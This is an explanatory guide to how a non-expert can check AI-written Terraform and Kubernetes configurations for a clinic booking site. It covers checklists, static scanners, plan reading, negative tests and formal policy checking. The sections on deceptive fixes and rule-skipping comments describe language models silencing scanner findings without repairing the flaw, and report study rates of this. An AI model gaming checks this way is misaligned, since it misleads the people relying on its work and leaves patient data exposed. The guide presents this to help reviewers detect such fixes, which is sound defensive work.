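No one seems to have repeated the experiment with non-experts or with configurations that a model wrote. Braz and colleagues summarise some older studies of students, with conflicting results. In Oladele and Adedayo's study, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference.

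*How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) describes how novices review AI-written code without a written checklist. The students who had a model write code all inspected it, but most often by checking whether it "looked right". Several skimmed it for the elements they expected to see, which is an informal checklist that is only as good as the student's expectations. The manager has almost no expectations about Terraform, so a written checklist would have to provide them.

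*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching platform that adds small, realistic bugs to AI-written code for students to find and repair. Researchers could test a checklist in a similar way by planting faults such as A to E in Terraform code and giving the checklist to half of the reviewers.

### Ticking without looking

A common objection to checklists is that people fill them in without thinking. The experiment provides some support for this, since a few developers said they had ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. The warning about unanswered questions could make developers choose an answer, but it could not make them look at the code first.

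Others looked but didn't know enough to answer. One developer with a checklist explained that they hadn't known MD5 was so weak and had thought it was a good choice. Making people take a question more seriously doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to answer it. They could have answered "Does the code use MD5?" by searching the code for "MD5".

Some evidence also favours checklists. Of the 76 developers who received one, 32 found it helpful, and some said that an item had made them recheck a line they had passed over. Braz and colleagues also cite Smarjov's study of a checklist from OWASP, a web application security project. Outside researchers were nearly three times as likely to find a new vulnerability in software whose developers hadn't followed the checklist. But careful teams may be more likely to use checklists, which could explain the difference.

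Asking for an explanation or a piece of evidence can discourage reviewers from ticking items without checking them. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices had to find and fix a fault without AI. Six of the 26 who had previously used an AI tool freely succeeded, compared with 16 of the 26 who could use it only after explaining their intentions and 18 of the 26 who had worked without it. Participants gave their explanations before the AI helped them, not during a review, so the result supports asking for evidence on a checklist only by analogy.

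### Eight questions for the booking site

The manager answers each question in the following list by pointing to something. He can ask the model to find the relevant line, but he has to see it himself, because a model's notes can contradict the files it wrote. He can answer "I don't know", but then he doesn't approve the site yet. Nobody has tested the list, and it covers only this kind of site.

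| Question | Evidence to point to | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can anyone outside the system connect to the database? | `publicly_accessible` is false or missing, and every firewall rule for the database names the web servers, not a range of addresses | A |
| 2. Can anyone on the internet try to log in to the servers themselves? | No firewall rule opens port 22 or 3389 to `0.0.0.0/0` | |
| 3. Does the file contain any passwords or keys? | Searches for "password", "secret" and "key" find no actual values | |
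| 4. Which buckets can the web servers use, and what can they do there? | A list of named buckets and actions that the manager agrees with | B |
| 5. What does each bucket hold, and who may read it? | The manager's answer, written next to the bucket's public access settings | C |
| 6. How many days of backups does the database keep? | A number above zero after `backup_retention_period` | D |
| 7. If someone deleted the database today, what would be left? | `deletion_protection` is true and `skip_final_snapshot` is false | D |
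| 8. Where does the site keep accounts, bookings and letters, and what happens to each when AWS replaces a server? | For each, a database or bucket that the file declares | E |

Questions 2 and 3 don't match any of the five faults. They are on the checklist because open login ports and passwords written into the file are common in generated configurations, and the author of a checklist doesn't know in advance which faults a file will have.

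The manager can still give wrong answers. On question 1, he might find one narrow firewall rule but miss another in a different file that admits everyone. On question 2, he might not realize that a rule opening ports 0 to 65535 includes port 22, because the number 22 doesn't appear in it.

Question 4 is the hardest to answer from the file. If the manager looks for asterisks, he will object to `"${aws_s3_bucket.docs.arn}/*"`, which is harmless in the servers' permissions because it means the files in one named bucket. He will also miss a line that contains no asterisk but attaches AWS's ready-made policy `AmazonS3FullAccess`, which gives the servers the same power as fault B. The answer to question 4 is therefore a list of buckets, which he can judge himself, though he may need help to produce it.

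To answer question 5, the manager needs to know what is in each bucket. If he thinks that `docs` holds leaflets, he will decide that public access is fine. He should ask for the name of one file that the site will store there. A published list can't answer the question for him, because it doesn't take into account what each bucket holds. AWS's version of the CIS benchmark says that buckets should block public access, which is right for the letters but wrong for the home page's photographs.

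Question 7 is about what would be left after someone deleted the database. The seven days of backups he found for question 6 may not count, because AWS removes them along with the database by default. Good answers to both questions don't prove that anyone can restore the data. The Kubernetes documentation advises people to verify that they can.

### Why fault E needs a question about purpose

Checking against a list of settings would miss Fault E because neither of its settings is wrong on its own. A benchmark can require `--anonymous-auth` to be false, but no value of `max_size` is insecure.

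The same fault could pass Restricted, the strictest level of the Pod Security Standards, which allows a manifest to use `emptyDir`, a temporary folder that Kubernetes deletes when it removes the Pod. NSA and CISA's guide uses one in its example of a locked-down container to give the program somewhere to write. This works well for temporary files, but if a model followed the example for a booking site and stored the appointments there, they would be lost whenever Kubernetes replaced the Pod.

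For question 8, the manager starts with the data the clinic must not lose and looks for where the file stores it. He can point to the database for accounts and the bucket for letters. For bookings, he will find `/var/lib/clinic/bookings.db`, which he could easily accept by mistake because "db" looks like "database". Only a database or bucket that the file declares therefore counts as an answer, and `bookings.db` is neither.

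He could write more questions about purpose by going through his original request and asking for evidence that the configuration does each thing he asked for. But he has to make each question specific. He could tick "Does the site keep working when a server fails?" because the pages still load, even if appointments have been lost. "If a server fails, will Tuesday's ten o'clock appointment still be there?" is harder to tick by mistake.

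## Static analysis

A scanner automatically checks a configuration file against a long list of rules. The rules resemble the checklist questions that a reviewer can answer from the file alone, such as whether a firewall allows connections from anyone, and the scanner applies all of them in seconds. The clinic manager could run one without reading any Terraform, but he would still have to decide what to do about the results.

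### From file to findings

Checkov, Trivy and KICS differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. The scanner parses the file, which means that it converts the text into a structure of resources, settings and values.
2. It works out how the resources are linked. In the clinic's file, the line `vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.database.id]` links the database to its firewall.
3. It applies each rule to every resource of the types that the rule covers.
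4. It prints a finding for each broken rule, usually with the rule's identifier, a short description, the name of the resource and the line numbers.

Checkov's index of rules includes one for fault A, the open database. Its identifier is CKV_AWS_17, and it requires that databases in RDS are not publicly accessible. In plain logic, it amounts to this:

```text
for each resource of type aws_db_instance:
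    if publicly_accessible is true:
        report CKV_AWS_17 for this resource
    otherwise:
        pass
```

This rule can pass a database with no `publicly_accessible` line because Terraform's default for that setting is safe. The default for backups is not safe, so a rule about backups has to report a missing line. Whoever writes the rules needs to know these defaults, but the manager doesn't.

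This rule covers only half of fault A because it does not check the firewall. If someone restricted the firewall to the web servers but left `publicly_accessible = true`, strangers could no longer connect, but Checkov would still report the database. If someone instead changed only the setting to `false`, the finding would disappear. The database would have no public address, but any other machine on the clinic's private network could still try to log in.

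Other rules follow links between resources. For example, the monitoring company Datadog documents a rule that flags any private network in AWS without a flow log, a separate resource that records the network's traffic. To find the same flaw by hand, a reviewer would have to search every file to confirm that no flow log refers to the network.

### Rules for the five faults

The table compares the faults with rules in Checkov's index, as the index words them.

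| Fault | Relevant rules | Would they flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: database open to the internet | No public databases (CKV_AWS_17) | Yes |
| B: servers may do anything to every bucket | No full administrator privileges (CKV_AWS_62), no `*` as an action (CKV_AWS_63) | No, but a rule about wildcard resources would |
| C: letters readable by everyone | Block public policies (CKV_AWS_54), restrict public buckets (CKV_AWS_56), no access for "any principal" (CKV_AWS_70) | Yes, three times |
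| D: no backups, no deletion protection | A rule that requires these settings for this type of database | Yes, if the scanner has one |
| E: bookings on a server's own disk | No passwords or keys in startup scripts (CKV_AWS_46) | No |

Fault B shows how easily someone can misread a rule's description. Two rules sound as though they should catch it, since the web servers have far too much power. But the action is `s3:*`, which allows anything within the storage service, rather than a bare `*`, which would allow anything in AWS, so the permissions don't extend to the whole account. Only a rule that checks the other asterisk, in `Resource = "*"`, would flag the line.

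Rules are useful for fault D because they can report omissions. Checkov has one that requires recovery backups for DynamoDB, another AWS database. A similar rule for the clinic's database would flag the zero after `backup_retention_period`. It would also flag a file without that line, an omission the manager would almost certainly have missed. He can search the index for `aws_db_instance` to see which rules cover his database, and the descriptions are short and mostly in plain English.

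Checkov has a rule that covers the script containing fault E. The rule, CKV_AWS_46, checks the startup scripts in launch templates for passwords and keys. It would find none and pass the script, including the line that puts the appointments in `/var/lib/clinic/bookings.db`.

Static analysis misses fault E because nothing in the file indicates that `bookings.db` holds data the clinic must not lose. The fault involves two resources, but that alone doesn't explain the miss, since the flow log rule also depends on two. An engineer could write a rule against any startup script that names a file on a replaceable server's disk. That would catch fault E, but it would also flag every server that keeps temporary files there, which is normal. To write a rule that flags only the harmful case, she would need to know which files matter to the clinic, and knowing that would make the rule mostly unnecessary.

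### What a clean scan proves

A clean scan means that the resources the scanner could read broke none of the rules it applied. This is useful if the manager knows what those rules are. If they included CKV_AWS_17 and the scanner read the database's settings, he can rule out a database with `publicly_accessible = true`. There may still be flaws that no rule describes, and he learns almost nothing about whether the system suits the clinic.

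How much a clean scan rules out depends on the scanner. Shaw ran three of them on the same 1,196 generated files:

| Scanner | Findings | Average per file |
|---|---|---|
| Checkov | 14,017 | 11.7 |
| KICS | 14,033 | 11.7 |
| Trivy | 10,753 | 9.0 |

Trivy reported about 23 per cent fewer findings than the other scanners. They all scanned the same files, so the difference comes from which rules they have, how they count violations and how much of each file they can interpret. Checkov and KICS reported almost the same number of findings, but they may have found different problems, because different rules can produce similar totals. A higher total doesn't make a scanner better, since the extra findings may be trivial.

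A scan can also be clean because the scanner couldn't read the file. Shaw warns that scanner output deteriorates silently when this happens, so the manager might see neither findings nor an error. To check for this, the manager can plant a fault in a copy of the configuration by setting `publicly_accessible` to true, then scan the copy. If Checkov doesn't report the database, a clean scan of the original is very weak evidence that the configuration is secure.

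Whoever writes a file can also switch off individual rules. Checkov, for example, ignores a rule for any resource that contains a comment with `checkov:skip` and the rule's identifier. Engineers use these comments for legitimate exceptions, but a model can add them too. The manager should search the file for "skip" and "ignore" and ask for the reason behind each exception.

### Forty findings

In Shaw's tests, the three scanners together averaged 32 findings per file. A manager who runs all three on a complete booking site could easily get 40.

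One finding would be the public database. Another would probably be CKV_AWS_23, which requires a written description for every firewall rule, because the excerpt from the clinic's database firewall has none. The public database is more serious than a missing description because it lets strangers try to guess the password to patients' records. The free version of Checkov doesn't show this difference, because Checkov reports severity only with a commercial subscription. All 14,017 of its findings in Shaw's data therefore have an unknown severity.

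Trivy and KICS do rate severity. Their critical findings made up 2 per cent of all findings from the three scanners, and their high-severity findings made up almost 10 per cent. At those rates, a list of forty would contain about one critical finding and four high ones, and the manager could reasonably read those five first.

These ratings take no account of the clinic, though, because each rule has a fixed severity. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) criticises scanners for this, because violations of the same rule can differ greatly in impact. For example, a flaw would get the same rating whether it affected the clinic's letters or its home-page photographs. Companies also rate the same problem differently. A missing flow log has low severity in Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* and medium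 severity in Datadog's documentation.

The finding about the photographs is a false alarm for the manager's purposes. The scanner read the setting correctly, but the setting is right for that bucket. He can dismiss the finding because he knows what the bucket holds, but he can't dismiss one about encryption keys unless someone explains it. After dismissing ten harmless findings, he may well dismiss the eleventh without reading it properly.

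Professionals have the same trouble with long lists of findings. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 19 people from industry and research. Participants found the number of findings overwhelming and didn't know where to start. The most experienced survey respondent observed that people often lack the motivation to begin reviewing a thousand findings.

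Grouping the findings by resource makes the list much shorter. The three findings for fault C, and any duplicates from other scanners, all concern who may read the contents of `docs`. The manager can then rank the groups by what a stranger could do or what the clinic could lose. Findings about public access, passwords, permissions and backups should come before those about descriptions and logs, whatever their official severity.

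If the manager pastes the whole list into a chat and asks the model to fix everything, the model might make the photographs private and break the home page. He would notice that, but he is less likely to notice a change that passes the scan and leaves the flaw in place.

### Explanations written by a model

A language model can translate a finding into plain English, which seems to be what the manager needs. Johnson and colleagues built SAFE, a tool that does this for programmers. An ordinary scanner finds the problems, and the model only explains them.

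In the first test of a prototype, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots and judged whether reported vulnerabilities were real. Some reports came with the prototype's GPT-4 explanations and others with the output of Qodana, a conventional scanner. Thirteen of the 20 preferred the prototype, and participants rated its explanations clearer, at 4.45 on a six-point scale against 3.45 for Qodana's.

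Their judgements did not measurably improve. The table shows the share of vulnerabilities that they classified correctly:

| Group | With GPT-4's explanations | With Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Saw GPT-4's explanations first | 52% | 56% |
| Saw Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and with ten people in each group the study could only have detected a large effect. Still, the results suggest that people can find an explanation much clearer without getting better at deciding whether the problem exists. The prototype's fixed format also sometimes led GPT-4 to explain a false alarm as if it were a real vulnerability. A programmer might catch this by reading the code, but the explanation would give the manager a reason to worry about a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

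Johnson and colleagues then redesigned the tool so that the model has to look up the definition of the rule the code broke and read the relevant code before it explains anything. Each explanation starts with a one-sentence summary, then covers what the problem is, why it matters in this program, where it is and how to fix it. The scanner's original message stays available next to the explanation.

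To test the redesign, the researchers had 24 participants use both the old and new versions on findings in a Java project. They varied the order of the versions and which findings each was used on, so that neither version benefited from practice or easier problems.

With the new version, the average usability score rose from 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100, and the odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times as high. If half of the fixes had been correct with the old version, about 72 per cent would have been correct with the new one. Participants were no better at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms, and no faster, but Johnson and colleagues don't take those two results as evidence that the versions are equally good. They also can't tell which part of the redesign helped, because they changed several things at once.

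Trust didn't increase either. In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the tool for taking them to the right place quickly. They wanted it to find and explain problems while they made the decisions and applied the fixes.

This division of labour is sensible for someone who can read code, but the manager can't check an explanation against the Terraform, so he would lack the safeguard the participants relied on. The experiment also had no group without explanations, because both versions used a model. It therefore provides little evidence about people new to scanners, beyond a reason to prefer explanations that refer to their own files over general ones.

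An explanation would be most useful to the manager if it ended in a question he could answer from what he knows about the clinic, rather than "Is this a true positive?" For example, it could say, "This setting lets anyone download every file in `docs`, which holds patients' letters. Should strangers be able to do that?"

### A deceptive fix of fault B

A deceptive fix makes a finding disappear but leaves the flaw in place. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive. The model may have just made the smallest change that satisfied the rule.

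Suppose the manager's scanner has a rule that reports any permission whose resource is exactly `*`. It flags this part of fault B:

```hcl
Statement = [{
  Effect   = "Allow"
  Action   = "s3:*"
  Resource = "*"
}]
```

He pastes the finding into the chat and asks the model to fix it. The model returns this:

```hcl
Statement = [{
  Effect   = "Allow"
  Action   = "s3:*"
  Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::*"
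}]
```

The finding disappears because the resource is no longer exactly `*`. The new value still covers every file in every S3 bucket, although its long prefix makes it look more specific. Every S3 bucket's full name in AWS begins with `arn:aws:s3:::`, and the asterisk matches anything after that. An intruder who took over a web server could still delete the payroll archive.

A genuine fix names the bucket and the actions that the site needs:

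```hcl
Statement = [{
  Effect   = "Allow"
  Action   = ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"]
  Resource = "${aws_s3_bucket.docs.arn}/*"
}]
```

This version lets the servers fetch and store letters in `docs` and do nothing else in S3. Both fixes contain asterisks, so reviewers can't tell them apart by looking for those, but they can by answering question 4 on the checklist. After the deceptive fix, the answer is still that the servers can do anything in any bucket.

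The same trick works in Kubernetes. A manifest could omit `privileged: true` but give the container `SYS_ADMIN`, one of the most powerful Linux capabilities. A rule that looks only for privileged mode would pass the manifest.

Studies that count a repair as successful when the scanner stops reporting problems can't detect deceptive fixes. Ghorab and colleagues had language models correct Kubernetes files and accepted a correction if the file had a valid structure and three scanners no longer reported any problems. The best model succeeded 89.06 per cent of the time, or 98.50 per cent with a separate program that repaired structural errors. A file that passes three scanners is probably better than one that doesn't, but these percentages may include deceptive fixes.

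### How often models produce deceptive fixes

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tried to measure the problem with 28 Terraform modules that had one planted fault each and 68 real modules from public repositories. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind the current generation, were asked to repair them. Each model received the complete file and one Checkov finding, and was told to make a minimal patch that addressed only that finding. It had one attempt, and the prompt didn't explain what the Checkov rule was meant to prevent.

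These are the results for Gemini, the main model in the study:

| Check | Repairs that passed, of 96 |
|---|---|
| The targeted finding disappeared | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov reported nothing at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| Terraform accepted the file as valid | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform produced a plan | 38 (39.6%) |

Alsaid and colleagues treat the drop from 83.3 to 10.4 per cent as important evidence that removing one finding is a poor measure of success. But the prompt told the models to leave unrelated resources alone, so a model that followed that instruction would leave every other finding in place. The 39.6 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the test environment lacked components that many of the real modules depended on, and those modules couldn't produce a plan even before the repair. Terraform produced a plan for 85.7 per cent of the repairs to modules with planted faults and only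 20.6 per cent of the repairs to real ones.

For 37 of Gemini's repairs, the researchers could compare the plan before and after, and human reviewers judged whether the flaw was gone. All 23 repairs of planted faults were genuine. Of the 14 repairs to real modules, the reviewers judged that ten were deceptive, three were genuine and one failed to remove the finding. The paper's headline figure of 71.4 per cent is those ten out of 14, and because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 to 88 per cent. The reviewers judged nine of 14 repairs deceptive for GPT-4o and eight of 14 for Claude.

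Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involved a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which the paper may have misidentified. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a rule against permissions whose resource is `*`, much like the invented rule in the example above. But Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, describes APPSEC2_AWS_11, the rule with the matching number in its own product, as a check for missing flow logs. The paper's description is wrong unless the two numbering systems differ.

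If the findings were really about flow logs, the reviewers judged nine repairs by a requirement unrelated to the finding. A model asked to add a log and change nothing else should have left an existing wildcard permission alone. It might also have had to add permissions, since Palo Alto Networks' sample fix gives the flow log a role. That would fit the paper's result that nine of the ten deceptive fixes caused new Checkov findings. But it doesn't fit the paper's descriptions of individual cases, in which the model rearranged an existing wildcard, so it is unclear what happened.

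Other results in the paper also cast doubt on the 71.4 per cent figure. When the researchers supplied the missing components, 45 of the 68 real modules reached the comparison. The reviewers assessed 31 repairs under these conditions and judged 28 genuine, three failed and none deceptive. The totals suggest that these 31 were in addition to the original 14, in which case ten of the 45 repairs to real modules were deceptive, or 22 per cent. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. For example, it reports that 80 per cent of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes caused new findings, but no whole number out of nine gives 80 per cent.

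An older study by Low and colleagues found a similar order of magnitude. According to Alsaid and colleagues, GPT-4 removed 84.7 per cent of Checkov's alarms in that study, but 20.4 per cent of the apparent successes either failed validation or didn't address the problem. The 20.4 per cent therefore includes broken files as well as deceptive fixes. None of these numbers is a reliable estimate for a current model, but fault B shows that the manager can't treat the disappearance of a finding as proof of a repair.

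Alsaid and colleagues offer a short program that searches Terraform's plan for permissions whose resource is `*`. It would catch a wildcard that a model had moved elsewhere in the policy, but it would miss `arn:aws:s3:::*` in the example because it, too, matches only when the whole value is an asterisk.

They also suggest telling the model what the rule is meant to achieve, though they haven't tested this. The manager can do this without knowing the rule. If he writes "Make this finding go away", the model could respond by changing only how a permission is written. "The web servers must be able to store and fetch letters in `docs`, and must not be able to touch any other bucket" describes the result he wants and gives him something to check in the new file.

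## Tests, previews and formal checks of what a configuration does

The clinic manager can also check that result on a running copy of the system. Someone logs in to a web server and tries to open a file in another bucket. If AWS refuses, the manager has evidence that the servers can't read that file, without having to read any Terraform. Terraform's plan, which previews the changes a file would make, is an earlier and cheaper source of information.

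### Reading a plan

Producing a plan changes nothing, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. Terraform marks each action in the plan with a symbol. The meanings below come from Terraform's printed legend, as reproduced in course notes by KodeKloud, a training company.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the manager should ask |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | Create | Did I ask for this? |
| `~` | Update in place | Which setting changes, and from what to what? |
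| `-` | Destroy | Does it hold anything we need? |
| `-/+` | Destroy, then create a replacement | Where will the data go? |

The last symbol is the easiest to underestimate. Suppose the site has been running for three months when a scanner reports that the database isn't encrypted. The manager asks the model to fix this, and the model adds one line, `storage_encrypted = true`. It looks like a pure improvement, but AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so the next plan contains something like this:

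```text
  # aws_db_instance.clinic must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "clinic" {
      ~ address           = "clinic.abc123.rds.amazonaws.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

If the manager types "yes", Terraform deletes the database holding every patient's account and creates an empty one. Because of fault D, there is nothing to restore. The summary line is easy to misread because it counts the replacement as one addition and one deletion, and "0 to change" sounds reassuring.

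Mintlify's *Execution plans*, a copy of Terraform's documentation, explains that the provider (here, the plug-in for AWS) returns to Terraform a list of the settings that require a replacement when changed. phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* calls these settings immutable. A non-expert doesn't need to know them in advance, because Terraform prints "forces replacement" next to them.

The manager can search every plan for "destroyed" and "replaced" before he approves it. The first deployment should have no matches, because nothing exists yet. Later, if a match involves a database or bucket, he should not approve the plan until someone explains how the data will survive. If he has turned on deletion protection, the plan will still show the database being deleted, but AWS will block the deletion and Terraform will stop with an error.

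### What a plan leaves out

Terraform can't know some values in advance, such as the address that AWS will give a new database. It prints "(known after apply)" instead. This is usually harmless, but in the clinic's first plan it would typically hide fault C:

```text
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "docs" {
      + bucket = (known after apply)
      + policy = (known after apply)
    }
```

The policy includes the bucket's full name, which Terraform treats as unknown until AWS has created the bucket. If any part of the policy is unknown, Terraform leaves out the whole text, including the asterisk that lets everyone in. The manager would have to go back to the file to see the asterisk.

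Fault E is unreadable in the plan because the configuration encodes the startup script before passing it to AWS. The plan shows the script as a string beginning `IyEvYmluL2Jhc2gK`. Terraform also prints "(sensitive value)" in place of passwords and other secrets, as KodeKloud notes.

The plan also covers only Terraform's own actions. When a web server fails, AWS replaces it without involving Terraform, so no plan will show the manager that he is about to lose Tuesday's bookings. A deceptive fix and a genuine one also both appear in the plan as an update in place.

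Even an error-free plan can fail when Terraform carries it out, for example because AWS doesn't offer the chosen type of server in that region. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which models write Terraform, try to deploy it in a sandbox and use the errors to repair it. The system's best score on the IaC-Eval benchmark was 74.02, with GPT-5. Without feedback from attempted deployments, the score was 56.93. That feedback included errors from the plan, so the drop doesn't show how much the deployments added on their own.

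### Positive and negative tests

A positive test checks that something works, such as whether the booking page loads or a patient can download her letter. The manager's trial of the site included only positive tests, and the site passed them despite its five faults.

A negative test checks that something fails when it should, such as a stranger's request for a patient's letter. The test passes if the stranger gets an error message. Few people would try this unprompted, because a normal user has no reason to ask for something they shouldn't get.

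In a negative test, the attempt can fail for the wrong reason. If the tester mistypes the database's address, for example, the connection will fail and the database will seem closed. The tester can catch such errors by running each test once on a copy that still has the fault. If the attempt succeeds there and fails on the repaired copy, the repair probably made the difference. Positive tests still matter, because a database that is switched off will also pass a negative test.

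### Five tests for the booking site

These tests belong in a separate AWS account with invented patients, because three of them deliberately destroy something.

| Fault | Test | With the fault | After a genuine repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: database open to the internet | From outside the clinic's network, try to connect to the database on port 5432 | The connection opens | The attempt times out |
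| B: servers may do anything to every bucket | From a web server, delete a dummy file in a second bucket | The file is gone | "Access Denied", and the file is still there |
| C: letters readable by everyone | Without logging in, open the address of a test letter, then the address of the bucket | The letter opens, and the bucket's address lists every file | "Access Denied" both times |
| D: no backups, no deletion protection | Create a patient, delete the database through Terraform, then restore it | Terraform deletes it at once, and there is nothing to restore | AWS refuses at first; after an authorised deletion, the restored copy contains the patient |
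| E: bookings on a server's own disk | Book Tuesday at ten, terminate every web server and wait for a replacement | The site returns without the booking | The booking is still there |

For fault A, a short command is enough on a Mac or Linux computer connected through a phone:

```text
nc -vz DATABASE_ADDRESS 5432
```

The test for fault B has to run on a web server, because if the manager tries to delete the file from his own computer, he tests his own permissions, which probably allow it. The server should still be able to store and fetch a letter in `docs`. If it can't, the repair has blocked access that the server needs.

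The test for fault C can give a false alarm, because a well-built site may give a patient a temporary signed link that lets anyone with the full link open the letter until the link expires. The tester should remove the question mark and everything after it from the address before trying it. The tester should then log in as a second invented patient and try to open the first patient's letter, because a site can block people who aren't logged in and still let patients read each other's files.

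Fault D takes the most work. The tester should delete the database through Terraform, because AWS's web page offers to make a final copy whatever the configuration specifies. When deletion protection stops him, he switches it off and continues. AWS restores the data into a new database with a new address, so someone also has to point the site at it. He should record how long this takes, because a real accident would keep patients out of their accounts for at least that long. A bad update can damage records without deleting the database, so the tester should also restore one of the daily backups and look up the same patient in it.

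The test for fault E can miss the fault if the tester restarts the server instead of terminating it, because a restart keeps the disk and the booking survives. It can also miss the fault if several servers are running and the tester terminates only one, because the booking may be on another.

The manager could run the tests for A and C himself, and would probably pay someone for an afternoon to run the others. He can judge the results either way, because he only has to see whether a letter opens or a booking is still there.

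### A missing access rule

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a flaw in early 2026 that one negative test would have exposed. Its founder wrote publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. Wiz, the security company that reported the flaw, describes it in *Hacking Moltbook*.

Moltbook kept its data in a database hosted by Supabase, which lets a visitor's browser send requests directly to the database. The browser identifies the project with a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Publishing this key is normal and safe if the database has row-level security, which is a set of rules for which rows of each table a user may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules.

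Without logging in, Wiz's researchers used the key from the page to request the names and secret tokens of three agents. The database should have returned an error or an empty list, but it returned the tokens. The researchers could reach about 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone with an agent's token could take over its account. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* reports that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, also found the exposed tokens, and Wiz acknowledges that he discovered the flaw independently. His finding is useful corroboration because Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarming stories.

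In the negative test, the reviewer requests one row from every table without logging in and should get nothing back. The test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how the site works, but someone has to think of running it.

The repair took longer than the test. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the events that followed show how little one passed test can establish:

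| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes three tables, including the one with the tokens |
| 00:13 | It closes four more, including private messages |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change posts, and alters one to prove it |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

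If Wiz had repeated its original request at 23:30, the database would have refused it, so the test would have passed even though private messages were still open to anyone.

The same kind of flaw had already affected sites built with Lovable, a service that generates web applications from descriptions. Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that an automated scan of home pages alone found missing or inadequate rules in 170 of 1,645 Lovable projects (10.3 per cent). Lovable disputes that this is a vulnerability in its product, saying that each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). If Lovable is right, the responsibility falls on people much like the clinic manager.

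Lovable later added a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only that a table had some access rule, so a rule that admitted everyone would pass. On one site, Palmer found that the restrictions seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the proof of login from his request, he could read everything and even mark an unpaid order as paid. Testing only as a logged-in user would have missed this. His technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), therefore recommends testing both without logging in and as one user trying to reach another user's data.

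### Checking every request at once

More tests would catch more faults, but no one can try every request. An AWS permission policy may have to cover requests from any account, for hundreds of actions and any file name. Even if a test shows that a stranger can't download `letter-17.pdf`, some other request that should be refused might still succeed.

AWS's Zelkova can check a permission policy against all possible requests without sending any. It translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A program called a solver then looks for a request from outside that makes the formula true. Outsiders have access if the solver finds one, and don't if it proves that none exists. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe the method in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories,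 which means that the solver can reason about things like text and numbers as well as true and false.

AWS's policy language has a simple structure. AWS allows a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. A small example shows how the translation works. Suppose the manager complains that a marketing agency can read the patients' letters, and the model changes the bucket's policy to this:

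1. Allow anyone to read any file in `docs`.
2. Deny the marketing agency permission to read any file in `docs`.

Every request has three parts: who makes it, what action they want to take, and on which file. Each rule becomes a statement about those parts:

```text
R1 = (action is "read") AND (file is in docs)
R2 = (who is the agency) AND (action is "read") AND (file is in docs)

Allowed = R1 AND (NOT R2)
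```

R1 doesn't mention who is asking, because the rule applies to anyone. The question is whether some request makes "Allowed" true when the person asking is outside the clinic's account. Take a request to read `letter-17.pdf` in `docs`. R1 is true. R2 is true only if the agency is asking, so for everyone else R2 is false and "Allowed" is true. A stranger is outside the clinic's account and isn't the agency, so the answer is yes. The new rule shuts out one reader and leaves the letters open to the rest of the world. (An employee of the agency could get around it by logging out.)

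A reviewer who saw the word "deny" might easily think the policy was now strict. Backes and colleagues give a similar example in which a university bars students from reading the exam answers but lets everyone else read them.

Now suppose the model replaces the first rule with "Allow the web servers to read any file in `docs`". R1 becomes:

```text
R1 = (who is the web servers) AND (action is "read") AND (file is in docs)
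```

A request is allowed only if it comes from the web servers, and it counts as outside access only if it comes from someone outside the clinic's account. The web servers are inside the account, so no request can meet both conditions. This holds for every file name and every outsider, including ones nobody has thought of.

Safety usually can't be shown with a single example, but this claim is narrow enough to prove. The claim is only that one policy lets no outsider read one bucket, not that the clinic's site is secure, and the policy language has no loops or programs. The problem is still hard in theory, because wildcards such as `*` make it PSPACE-complete, which means at least as hard as any problem in NP. In practice, Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova, which runs several solvers at once and uses the first result, answered 99 per cent of a million randomly chosen questions within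 160 milliseconds.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, the abstract of a conference talk, argues that such formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. Simpler checks may be enough for a policy like the clinic's. But Backes and colleagues describe two policies for a message queue that are identical except that one has the prefix `ForAllValues:` before a condition. Both seem to accept messages only from a single approved source. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request doesn't include its source, so anyone can send a message. A check that looks for suspicious words would catch this only if someone had already written a rule for it, while Zelkova derives it from what the condition means.

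### Should this outsider have access?

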